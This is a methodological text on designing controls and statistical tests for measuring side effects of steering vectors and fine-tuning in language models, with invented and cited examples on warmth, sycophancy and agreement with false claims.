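It is easy to answer a question about oven temperature without warmth, but harder to write a neutral answer to a question about values. For example, a user in the training data for an honesty edit might ask what to tell a friend whose novel is bad. The honest answer recommends telling the truth kindly, and the opposite answer recommends calling the book brilliant. A neutral answer might say that it depends on the friendship and only the user can decide. After training on thousands of neutral answers like this, the control model may have learned to avoid taking a position on anything.

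This can distort the side effect in either direction, depending on the measure. Suppose the unedited model corrects 60% of users' false claims, the honest model 70% and the evasive control 45%. Comparing the honest model with the control gives an effect of 25 points, but 15 of them come from the control's evasiveness. If the researchers instead counted how often each model agrees with false claims, the same evasiveness would make the control look better, because a model that takes no position doesn't agree with them.

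One alternative is to use the original model's own answers to the value questions. Training on these should change the model very little, but a chat model's ordinary answers are often fairly honest already, so the comparison would measure the effect of additional honesty. Another is to recommend honesty in half of the answers and flattery in the other half. The control learns to take positions without consistently favoring either value, though it may also learn to be inconsistent. With any of these controls, researchers should report how often each model declines to take a position, so that readers can tell evasion from a change in values.

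## Prompting the unedited model to show the trait

Unlike the fine-tuning controls above, which keep the training but remove the trait, a *prompted persona* produces the trait without editing the model. Researchers instruct the original model to show the trait, usually in a system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the conversation. If a prompt that asks for warmth also makes the model agree with more false claims, part of the edit's side effect probably comes with warmth, however the model becomes warm.

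Researchers can prompt the unedited model to adopt a persona with the trait, to test whether editing the model has effects that prompting alone does not. They can use this control for both steering and fine-tuning. Random steering vectors serve a different purpose, which is to test whether the direction of an edit matters.

### Matching the trait level

A prompt that makes the model slightly warmer is too weak a control for an edit that makes it much warmer. The procedure therefore matches the amount of the trait:

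1. Score the target trait in the unedited and edited models, on questions like those in the side-effect tests.
2. Write several persona prompts of different strength and wording, and score the trait under each.
3. Before looking at any side effects, choose the prompts that bring the trait to the edit's level, or a weaker and a stronger prompt on either side of it.
4. Compare all other behaviours at that level.

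In the invented warmth example, suppose the scores are as follows:

| Condition | Warmth (0–100) | Agreement with false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 40 | 20% |
| Mild prompt | 55 | 24% |
| Moderate prompt | 65 | 28% |
| Strong prompt | 80 | 34% |
| Steered model | 70 | 34% |

The steered model's warmth is a third of the way from that of the moderate prompt to that of the strong one, so a prompted model of equal warmth should agree with about 28 + 6/3 = 30% of false claims. Prompting for the same warmth therefore accounts for about 10 points of the 14-point side effect, and the other 4 are attributable to steering. If researchers had not matched the models for warmth, they would have attributed none of the side effect to steering when comparing with the strong prompt, and 10 points when comparing with the mild one.

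Random vectors raised agreement to 23% on average, so the effect attributable to the warmth vector was 11 points when measured against them. Both figures can be right, because the warmth vector raises agreement much more than a random vector does, but any equally warm behaviour would produce most of its effect.

The 10 points that come with warmth still matter to users, so researchers should report the raw rise of 14 points beside the 4.

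The match depends on how researchers measure the trait. Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth with SocioT, an automatic score of how much more likely a text is to come from a friend than from a stranger, and had people confirm that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) checked several measures against people's ratings of which of two answers was more empathetic. SocioT agreed with those ratings 31% of the time, GPT-4o 78% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 80%. Empathy and warmth are not quite the same, but two groups that use different measures for the match could easily choose different prompts.

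A judge model may also count agreement as warmth. Matching the models on its scores would then partly match them on the side effect too, and the attributable effect would look too small. Scoring warmth on versions of the questions without false claims is safer.

Models with equal average trait scores can also differ in where the trait appears. A steering vector usually changes activations by the same amount at every token, whereas Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found in *Steer Like the LLM* that a prompt for sycophancy changed them strongly at some tokens and barely at others. An edited model might therefore be warm even when answering arithmetic questions, while a prompted one might be warm mainly towards people in distress. Scoring the trait separately for each kind of question would reveal this difference.

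### Comparisons that focus on the target

Many studies compare prompts with edits, but most mainly measure how well each method produces the target. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of steering on two Gemma 2 models. Each task covered 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model scored every answer as 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it addressed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Heyman and Vandeputte reproduce the figures for one task with the larger model, where prompting scored 1.075 and a steering vector built from average differences scored 0.322.

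The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which mixes the target with the side effects. An answer with 2 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency gets

3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5

and so does an answer with 1 for the concept and 2 for the others. The overall score therefore can't distinguish a strong intervention that makes answers less relevant from a weak one that does no harm. Wu and colleagues chose each steering strength for its overall score and did not match it to the prompt's effect. The benchmark also has no measure of other traits, such as honesty.

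Heyman and Vandeputte made a more controlled comparison of prompting and steering, using the persona-vectors method that Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. The method generates 40 questions from a description of a trait, along with five instructions that call for the trait and five that call for its opposite. The steering vector is the difference between the model's average activations under the two kinds of instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte built vectors from half of the questions and tested on the other half, with judge models scoring the answers for the trait and for coherence. They then adjusted the steering strength until the steered model's coherence score matched the prompted model's. The table shows trait scores out of 100, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

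| Model | Prompt | Ordinary vector, one layer | Steering trained to imitate prompts, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 28.9 | 92.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 30.2 | 96.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 34.8 | 83.9 |

This design holds one side effect, incoherence, fixed and compares the trait. A control for side effects needs to hold the trait fixed and compare the side effects. The results still suggest that, at equal trait levels, an ordinary vector would reduce coherence more than a prompt would, and researchers would be right to attribute the extra damage to steering. For Llama-3.2-3B, they would also need milder prompts to match the vector, because its trait score reached only 46.1 even when coherence fell to 80 out of 100. The last column suggests that the extra damage comes from a crude steering method, since the steering that imitates prompts did at least as well as the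 prompts themselves.

In their study of 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak also gave Llama 3.1 8B simple prompts of the form "You are [persona description]". Steering and prompting produced similar scores for personality traits (90.8 and 87.9 out of 100) and for misaligned behaviours such as deception (71.3 and 69.4). For public figures such as Marie Curie, prompting scored much higher than steering (89.1 against 51.4), probably because the model has to recall facts about the person.

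On average, steering had far larger side effects than prompting. Relevance averaged 44.0 with steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 with prompts on two models, and coherence averaged 49.3, against about 88. The steering averages cover all trials, including those at strengths where much of the text had already broken down, so the gap would probably be smaller at the strengths that matched the prompts' trait scores.

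Few studies use both a prompt and random vectors. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses random directions and a system prompt that tells the model to stay truthful. In another result about the target trait, steering the attention heads reduced how often two models switched to a wrong answer when challenged, from 40.7% to 34.4% in one and from 51.7% to 25.0% in the other.

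### Comparisons that include side effects

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested on thirteen models whether changing a summary's topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading difficulty affects its quality and its other properties. Prompting had almost no effect on quality, whereas strong steering led to repetition and invented facts.

The sentiment results show why steering and prompting should be compared at equal sentiment. In the smallest Llama model, average sentiment was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt for a positive summary. Steering gave 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2, so strength 1 is closer to the positive prompt. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, quality stayed stable under sentiment steering up to strength 1.5. If the smaller model behaves similarly, steering and prompting have similar side effects at equal sentiment,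 and most of the damage appears at strengths that change sentiment far more than the prompt does.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested this for warmth by giving Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o a system prompt that told them to be warm. The prompted models also made more errors than the same models without the prompt, by up to 14 percentage points in Qwen and 12 in Llama when users stated false beliefs. The effects were smaller and less consistent than those of fine-tuning. This is good evidence that some of the errors come with warmth, since prompting involves no training that could damage the model.

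It's harder to say how much of the remaining gap comes from fine-tuning. The system prompt contained the same warmth instructions that GPT-4o had followed when it rewrote the training data, but the prompted models may still have been less warm than the fine-tuned ones, and that alone could explain their smaller effects. The researchers could test this by comparing each prompted model with a fine-tuning checkpoint that was equally warm. Warmth rose mostly during the first two passes through the data, and they saved the open-weight models every half pass in that period.

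The instructions also differ. In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the rewriting prompt began with an instruction for GPT-4o to preserve all factual details, while the system prompt contains only instructions to change style. The prompted models thus had less encouragement to be accurate than GPT-4o had when it wrote the warm replies.

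Shi and colleagues tested this system prompt and seven others on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, using 11 datasets. They also scored empathy under each prompt, so their test with graded prompts is close to the procedure above. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on counselling questions, trivia, school-level maths and harmful requests.

| System prompt | Empathy (1–5) | Trivia correct | Maths correct | Safe replies |
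|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 3.67 | 73.2% | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| Light empathy | 3.91 | 74.0% | 89.6% | 83.0% |
| Moderate empathy | 4.18 | 74.0% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
| Warmth prompt from Ibrahim and colleagues | 4.34 | 62.0% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Extreme empathy | 4.73 | 72.0% | 86.1% | 88.3% |

Across the four graded prompts, maths scores fell steadily as empathy rose, as we would expect if the loss came with the trait. Trivia scores hardly changed across those prompts, but they were much lower with the warmth prompt. Interpolating between the moderate and extreme prompts predicts a trivia score of about 73.4% at the warmth prompt's level of empathy, and the model scored 11 points below that. An edit with the same empathy score and 68% on trivia would therefore look harmful compared with the graded prompts but beneficial compared with the warmth prompt. Part of the 11-point gap may come from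 the scoring, which required an exact match and could mark a chatty but correct answer as wrong.

Scoring the trait also keeps a failed prompt from being counted as a success. A prompt that asked for empathy only on emotional topics gave the best trivia score, 74.6%, but its empathy score on counselling questions was 3.35, lower than the minimal prompt's. The model had become less empathetic, so its trivia score is not evidence about whether adding warmth lowers accuracy.

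Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a larger set of conversations, with replies rewritten according to the same warmth prompt. This allows a direct comparison of asking and training, though without matching the level of warmth:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Minimal prompt | Warmth prompt | Warmth fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths correct | 39.0% | 64.6% | 41% |
| Medical reasoning correct | 43.4% | 21.7% | 41% |

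Subtracting the prompted result makes warmth fine-tuning appear to lower maths scores by about 24 points and raise medical reasoning scores by about 19, although it barely changed either. The prompt caused nearly all of both differences by raising maths scores and lowering medical reasoning scores. On GPT-4o-mini, the same prompt lowered maths scores. Warmth alone is unlikely to explain these inconsistent effects.

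Benchmarks that measure a broader range of side effects often have no prompted condition. Siu and colleagues found that steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Prompting the unedited models to be careful with facts would help show whether these shifts come from that care or from the steering itself.

### What a prompt adds besides the trait

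A persona prompt is an instruction, and obeying it can look like a side effect. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives an example from the AxBench prompts. The system prompt contains an instruction to refer to programming constructs "even if they don't directly relate to the question", and the user asks how to make a cake. An answer full of irrelevant code follows the prompt exactly, so it is weak evidence about whether an interest in programming makes a model's answers less relevant.

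The prompts in the empathy study have a subtler version of this problem. The extreme prompt makes emotional connection the model's highest priority, which implies that accuracy comes second, while the moderate prompt includes an explicit instruction to be accurate. The prompts therefore differ in their instructions about accuracy as well as in the amount of empathy requested. Persona prompts should not mention any behaviour that researchers plan to measure as a side effect, whether to encourage or forbid it.

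The model may also act out a caricature. A prompt that asks it to behave like the user's closest friend might make it imitate fictional friends who never contradict anyone, while a fine-tuned model might only have learned to phrase things more gently. The link between agreeable characters and sycophancy in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* could partly reflect how models portray agreeable people. Researchers can check this by comparing prompts that name a character with prompts that only describe behaviour, such as acknowledging the user's feelings. If both kinds of prompt produce equally warm replies but only the character prompts increase agreement, the role explains the increase better than warmth does.

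Safety training can interfere too, because the model can recognise a request for a harmful trait and resist it. In the smallest Llama model that Braun and colleagues tested, prompts raised toxicity only from 0.00 to 0.01. Steering at strength 2 raised it to 0.10 but degraded the text. Other models are more compliant. In Heyman and Vandeputte's experiment, prompts produced high scores for evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

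Even a harmless persona can make a model more cautious. Prompting GPT-4o-mini to be extremely empathetic raised its share of safe replies from 77.1% to 88.3%, perhaps because the prompt drew attention to the user's welfare. As with neutral fine-tuning that drifts, subtracting the prompted result from the edited model's result would make an edit that left safety unchanged look about 11 points less safe.

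For some traits, no prompt may produce the trait as strongly as the edit does. Bas and Novak found that steering raised hallucination scores by over 60 points more than prompting did. Researchers can then weaken the edit until it matches the strongest usable prompt, by lowering the steering strength or using an earlier fine-tuning checkpoint, but the result applies only to the weaker edit. Adding a little steering to the prompt can also strengthen the trait. In one Llama model, Braun and colleagues got strong toxicity at moderate steering strengths only by combining steering with prompting. But the control would then include the kind of edit it is supposed to exclude.

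Finally, prompts that ask for the same thing in different words can have different effects. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the activations that five equivalent prompts for sycophancy produced in Llama-3.2-3B. They also tested a method that imitates a prompt. From layer 10 onwards, the activations under this method were closer to those under the prompt it imitated than the five prompts' activations were to one another. Researchers should therefore use several prompts and report the spread of results, as with random vectors.

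### An irrelevant prompt of the same length

The minimal prompt in the empathy study has 24 words, and the warmth prompt has about 155, arranged as a list of detailed instructions. Shi and colleagues suspect that this structure helped Llama organise its reasoning, which would explain the jump in its maths score. Their eight prompts can't test this, because all the long ones are about tone or accuracy.

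The comparison still lacks a control for the warmth prompt. This would be a persona prompt with the same length and layout and a similar number of instructions, but no request for warmth. It might describe an assistant that prefers metric units, British spelling and dates with the day first. Researchers should check that this prompt leaves warmth at the unedited level and try several versions, since an apparently irrelevant persona may also have effects, as the bookshelf vector did.

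Let P be the rate of the side effect under the trait-matched prompt and Q the rate under the irrelevant one. As before, E is the rate under the edit and U the rate in the unedited model. The effect of asking for the trait is then P − Q, which gives

attributable effect = (E − U) − (P − Q)

In the invented example, suppose the irrelevant prompt raises agreement with false claims from 20% to 22%. Asking for warmth then adds 30 − 22 = 8 points, and the effect attributable to steering is 14 − 8 = 6 points. The earlier figure of 4 was too low because it counted the effect of a long prompt as part of the effect of warmth.

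This calculation assumes that a long prompt would change the edited model as much as the unedited one. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) gives a reason to check that assumption. It applied one anti-sycophancy vector at the same strength under three kinds of prompt and measured an unwanted side effect, reduced agreement with true statements. Agreement fell by 30.0 percentage points with a neutral prompt, 6.7 with a prompt describing the model as an expert, and 3.4 with the casual prompt used to build the vector. The test covered just three factual topics, but the differences are large.

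It is therefore better to run the edited model with the irrelevant prompt as well and subtract P from that result. Both models then have prompts of the same length, so the comparison no longer depends on the assumption. If the steered model agrees with 36% of false claims under the irrelevant prompt, the attributable effect is again 36 − 30 = 6 points. If it agrees with 45%, the effect is 15 points, and the side effect of steering depends heavily on the accompanying prompt.

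## Testing one edit against several controls

A study that uses several controls gets several estimates of the same side effect. In the invented warmth example, the unedited model agrees with 20% of false claims and the steered model agrees with 34%. Suppose researchers also fine-tune a second copy of the model for warmth, which agrees with 38%, and run a full set of controls on the same prompts. The table gives new invented figures for the controls, each averaged over many vectors, prompt wordings or training runs.

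| Edit | Compared with | Agreement in the comparison | Difference in points | What the researchers can say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering (34%) | Unedited model | 20% | 14 | Steering with this vector raises agreement by 14 points. |
| Steering | Random vectors | 22% | 12 | The warmth vector raises agreement by 12 points more than an average random vector of matched strength. |
| Steering | Unrelated-contrast vectors | 27% | 7 | It raises agreement by 7 points more than an average vector built the same way from an unrelated contrast. |
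| Steering | Persona prompt, equal warmth | 31% | 3 | Steering raises agreement by 3 points more than a prompt that makes the model equally warm. |
| Fine-tuning (38%) | Unedited model | 20% | 18 | Fine-tuning on the warm data raises agreement by 18 points. |
| Fine-tuning | Neutral fine-tuning | 26% | 12 | The warm data raise agreement by 12 points more than unrelated harmless data. |
| Fine-tuning | Prompt-matched fine-tuning | 29% | 9 | Warm answers raise agreement by 9 points more than plain answers to the same prompts. |

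All seven sentences can be true at once. The 12-point figure appears for both edits, but it means something different for each because random vectors and neutral training data control for different causes.

The controls don't justify dividing the 14-point side effect into 2 points for disturbance, 5 for the way the vector was built, 4 for warmth and 3 for whatever remains. On their own, random vectors raise agreement by 2 points, unrelated vectors by 7 and the persona prompt by 11, which adds up to 20, more than the whole side effect. The causes overlap, since an unrelated vector also disturbs the activations, and two causes together may have a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects.

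### How many draws a test needs

The 12-point gap between the warmth vector and the random vectors might still be luck. If the warmth vector were just one more random vector, each of the B + 1 vectors would be equally likely to have the largest effect. The warmth vector would therefore come first with probability 1/(B + 1), which is the smallest p-value that B random draws can give. If b of the random vectors do at least as well as the real one,

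p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

A test against randomly drawn controls needs at least 19 draws to reach the 5% level and 99 to reach the 1% level. Gao and colleagues averaged five random vectors in one experiment, which could not give a p-value below 1/6, and used ten covariance-matched vectors in another, which could not give one below 1/11. They used these controls to adjust and compare effect sizes, and a few vectors can be enough for that.

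A common mistake is to use b/B instead of (b + 1)/(B + 1). Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this produces too many false positives. With 20 draws and a 5% level, b/B lets an edit pass even if one random vector beats it, so an edit no different from a random vector passes with probability 2/21, or 9.5%.

Cha, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* that adding a draw can make a test less likely to detect a real effect. At the 5% level, the edit has to beat every random vector whether there are 19 or 20, so the twentieth only makes the test harder to pass. They recommend choosing the number of draws, B, so that (B + 1) times the significance level is a whole number, which gives 19, 39 or 59 draws at the 5% level. The loss of power from a slightly worse choice is small.

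More draws also cannot make up for too few test prompts. Luo and colleagues used 999 draws per family in their positive controls and point out that this gives a finer p-value without reducing the noise from their 512 test items.

### Several control families

When researchers test an edit against three control families at the 1% level each, the chance of at least one false positive can be as high as 3%. *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) gives a correction that keeps this chance at or below the chosen level, no matter which families the edit truly fails to beat. Researchers sort the p-values for the m families from smallest to largest, then multiply the smallest by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, down to 1 for the largest. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, they raise it to match. They then conclude that the edit beats every family whose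 adjusted value is at or below the significance level.

Suppose the researchers test the warmth vector against 99 draws from each of three families:

| Family | Draws that do at least as well | p-value | Multiply by | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Sign-randomized vectors | 1 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Unrelated-contrast vectors | 8 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

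At the 5% level, the warmth vector beats the first two families and fails to beat the unrelated contrasts.

The correction increases the number of draws needed, because the smallest possible adjusted p-value is now m/(B + 1) for m families with B draws each. The early SteerCheck run used three families with 100 draws each, so its smallest possible value was 3/101, or about 0.03. With three families, researchers need 299 draws per family to reach 0.01. The SteerCheck audit required an adjusted value below 0.01 and used 320 draws per family, which is enough to meet that requirement.

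The mistaken formula does much more harm here because it can give a p-value of exactly zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any number. Phipson and Smyth give the example of a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random relabellings each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of zero, and no correction for multiple tests would remove them.

Researchers may instead want to make a single claim, that the edit beats every family. Statisticians call the test of this claim an intersection–union test. It needs no correction if the researchers make only this claim. When the claim is false, there is at least one family that the edit does not truly beat, and the edit has at most a 1% chance of passing the test against that family. The p-value for the joint claim is the largest of the separate p-values. The researchers need Holm's correction if they also want to name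 the individual families that the edit beat.

Luo and colleagues required the edit to beat every family after Holm's correction, which is stricter than necessary for the joint claim. The correction did not cause the edit's failure against sign-randomized vectors, because Holm's method multiplied that p-value, 0.0156, by 1.

A joint test is harder to pass than a single comparison. If an edit has a 90% chance of beating each of three families of controls and the results are independent, it has only a 73% chance of beating all three. In practice the chance is usually somewhat higher, because the same edit appears in every comparison, which makes the results related. Luo and colleagues warn that we can learn only as much from a failure as the weakest part of the test allows. Researchers should therefore report the result for each family as well as the overall result.

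### Dozens of side effects

Studies of side effects often test many behaviours at once. Ong and colleagues tested 3,432 pairs of steered and measured behaviours in Gemma-3-4B. If steering had no side effects, testing each pair at an uncorrected 5% level would flag about 172 of them. Holm's method would prevent this, but it would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/3,432, or about 0.000015, and would miss many real effects.

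They instead controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged effects that are false. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, researchers sort the m p-values and find the highest rank k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × q

where q is the false discovery rate they are willing to accept. They then flag the k smallest. With q at 5%, Ong and colleagues flagged 1,124 pairs, so the cut-off was about 0.016, and on average no more than about 56 of those pairs should be false. The usual guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way, which researchers cannot take for granted when one edit shifts many behaviours together.

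These tests checked whether each behaviour changed as steering strength varied. A flagged pair is therefore evidence of a side effect, but it doesn't show that a random vector would have left the behaviour unchanged. To attribute the effects to the edit, researchers would need a p-value against a control family for every behaviour, which can take many draws. If only one of 66 side effects is specific to the edit, its p-value must be at most 0.05/66, which takes at least 1,319 draws. If 33 are specific, the cut-off rises to 0.025 and 39 draws can be enough. Researchers can reduce the work by scoring each random vector on all 66 behaviours in the same run.

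### Why one control run is one control

The measured difference between an edit and a control depends on the sample of prompts and the answers sampled for each prompt. For steering, it also depends on which random vectors the researchers draw. For fine-tuning, it also depends on the random seeds of both the edited and the control model, since a seed determines such things as the order of the training examples.

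Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation from prompts and answers:

total variance = variance between prompts + average variance between answers to the same prompt

Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the last term. Running both models on the same prompts reduces the variance between prompts, because a prompt that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by about 11 percentage points to be distinguishable if researchers use neither technique. The threshold falls to about 8 points with either one, and to between 2 and 4 with both.

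Neither technique removes the variation between training runs. Suppose researchers fine-tune r copies of the edited model and r copies of the control, and sample k answers from each copy to the same n prompts. Then approximately

variance of (E − C) = σ²(prompts) / n + 2σ²(answers) / (r n k) + 2σ²(runs) / r

Here σ(prompts) is the standard deviation across prompts of the true difference between the models. The other two σs are the standard deviations across repeated answers and across training runs. The last term does not depend on k, the number of answers.

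In the warmth example, prompt-matched fine-tuning left a difference of 9 points. Suppose the three standard deviations are 30, 40 and 3 points, and there are 500 prompts:

| Training runs of each model | Answers per prompt | Answers from each run | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5,000 | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 10 | 5,000 | 2.4 points |

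Adding four runs of each model nearly halves the standard error, while collecting a hundred times as many answers barely changes it. Researchers with one run of each model who accounted only for variation across prompts and answers would calculate a standard error of 1.6 and report 9 ± 3 points, when the true uncertainty is nearly ±9 points.

This mistake is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation that sends a million packets in a single run, which yields "one experimental unit, observed a million times". It recommends reducing each run to one number and calculating the statistics across runs. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) shows the problem in its own data. Counting several related readings as independent makes the sample look about ten times as large as it is, and a difference that was not significant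 becomes significant without changing in size.

A single control run provides no data on the variation between runs. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks that draw all the problems of one kind from a single source. It also notes that standard errors tend to be too small when there are only a few sources. The same problem arises with only a few training runs. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) calculated its intervals both with its three trained models held fixed and with the models resampled along with the prompts. Resampling the models gave wider intervals, but these could reflect only the differences among those three models.

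Schreiber and Goldstein scored over a million answers in their study of insecure code, but they trained each open-weight model with only two seeds. Scoring more answers from the same models would measure the difference for each seed more precisely, but it would not show what difference a third seed would produce.

For steering, each random vector counts as one control run. The steering edit has no training seed, but its vector depends on the sample of contrast pairs used to compute it. Researchers can recompute the vector from different subsets of the pairs to see how much the side effect changes.

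Repeating the same design doesn't average out the effects of the choices built into it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this point about model evaluations, where differences caused by choices such as the scoring method shrink only when researchers average over several designs. The choice of neutral data is similar. Ten training runs on astronomy questions give a good estimate of the effect of training on astronomy questions, but may be a poor guide to the effect of training on law questions.

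### The average control and the most extreme one

Subtracting the controls' average effect from the edit's effect gives the size of the effect attributable to the edit. Comparing the edit's effect with those of the most extreme controls shows whether it is unusual. An edit can do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

In the warmth example, suppose 99 unrelated-contrast vectors give an average agreement of 27%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of the average is about 0.5 points, so the warmth vector's lead of 7 points over the average is far more than chance would explain. But the warmth vector's 34% is only 1.4 standard deviations above the average, and 8 of the 99 vectors produce at least as much agreement. The researchers can say that the warmth vector raises agreement more than the average unrelated vector, but not that its effect is exceptional among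 such vectors.

In the SteerCheck audit, the 320 isotropic vectors moved the score by 1.12 on average and by 2.78 at most. The real vector moved it by 4.23, which is 3.11 more than the average and 1.46 more than the maximum. The gap to the maximum is a poor measure of effect size because the maximum tends to rise as researchers draw more vectors, while a fixed percentile is more stable.

An interval around an adjusted effect may also leave out the variation between controls. Gao and colleagues report an average shift of 4.63 towards the old answer letter, with an interval from 4.59 to 4.67. They calculated the interval by resampling groups of questions while keeping the same five random vectors. Other random vectors would probably not overturn an effect this large, but the interval doesn't show how much they would change it.

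Ranking makes less sense when the controls are prompted personas. A rank-based p-value assumes that the edit could have been another member of the control family, but a steering vector is not another way to word a prompt. Researchers can instead estimate the average difference between the edit and the personas, with an interval that accounts for variation across both test prompts and persona wordings.

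### Showing that a side effect is absent

A nonsignificant difference between the edit and a control does not prove that they are equal. The steered model's rate of agreement with false claims is 3 points higher than the equally warm persona's. If the standard error is 3 points, the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 9. The difference isn't significant, but the data fit a difference of 6 points as well as they fit no difference.

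To show that an effect is absent, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject a difference above the margin and the other to reject a difference below the negative of the margin. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between those two limits. Drug regulators use this method to decide whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original.

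With a margin of 5 points, the comparison with the persona could turn out as follows:

| Standard error | 90% interval for the 3-point difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | −1.9 to 7.9 | The data show neither a difference nor equivalence |
| 1 point | 1.4 to 4.6 | Steering adds something, but less than the margin |

A difference can thus be statistically significant and still small enough to ignore.

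To claim that an edit has no side effect, researchers must also show that the edited model is equivalent to the unedited baseline. Suppose another fine-tuned model and the neutral control both agree with 26% of false claims, while the unedited model agrees with 20%. A precise equivalence test between the fine-tuned model and the control would show only that the edit adds little to the effect of training. The edited model would still agree with false claims more often than the unedited one, by 6 percentage points.

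Many studies are too small for an equivalence test to succeed. Ong and colleagues tested whether a steering vector's similarity to the model's refusal direction predicts its effect on refusals. The correlations in three models were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. Their intervals ruled out the moderate positive correlation that a safety check based on similarity would need, but they could not establish that the correlations lay between −0.2 and 0.2. They had only 46 to 51 steering vectors per model. By the standard approximation, passing the equivalence test would have required about 69 vectors even if the observed correlation were zero, which is more than the number of behaviours in the study.

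For harmful side effects, a one-sided version called a noninferiority test is often enough, because improvements don't need to be ruled out. Luo and colleagues used one to check whether anti-sycophancy vectors made models less likely to support users who were right. Three people rated the models' written answers about 64 facts, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept a drop of up to 10 percentage points in the share of correct answers.

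In DeepSeek, the vector raised the share of correct answers by 17 points when the user was wrong and by 3 when the user was right. The lower limit of the 99% interval for correct users was −6 points, so DeepSeek passed the noninferiority test. Qwen also passed, with no change for correct users, but its gain of under 2 points for mistaken users was not significant. An edit that does nothing can easily pass a noninferiority test, so researchers also need to show that the edit works.

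### Fixing the controls in advance

If researchers choose a control after seeing the results, they can report a side effect of 14, 12, 7 or 3 points from the same experiment. They can also choose among the controls within each family. Suppose random vectors give an average agreement of 22% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The lowest of five draws will average about 17%, and using it as the control will give an effect of about 17 points, which is more than the raw change. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers who expect a large effect may be quicker to find fault with the control vectors that shrink it.

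A plan written before the main experiment should therefore fix:

- the control families, how to build them and how to match their strength
- the number of draws and training runs, and when to stop adding more
- the side effects to test and the prompts for each
- the significance level, the correction for multiple tests and any equivalence margin
- the grounds for excluding a run, such as a coherence limit that applies equally to the edit and the control

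A small pilot on separate prompts helps researchers set these numbers. Luo and colleagues found in an early run that 100 draws were too few, and they simulated the statistical power of larger designs before the main audit. Gao and colleagues fixed each vector and its layer, position and strength before they tried any new assignment of answer letters.

Researchers sometimes need to depart from their plans. In some tests, the analysis program that Luo and colleagues had fixed in advance mistakenly pooled results for users who were right with results for users who were wrong. It also left out a planned accuracy measure. They corrected the program after seeing the output, kept the original reports and disclosed the change. They thought of measuring the control vectors' cosines only after the audit had failed, so they presented that analysis as an explanation and left the verdict unchanged.
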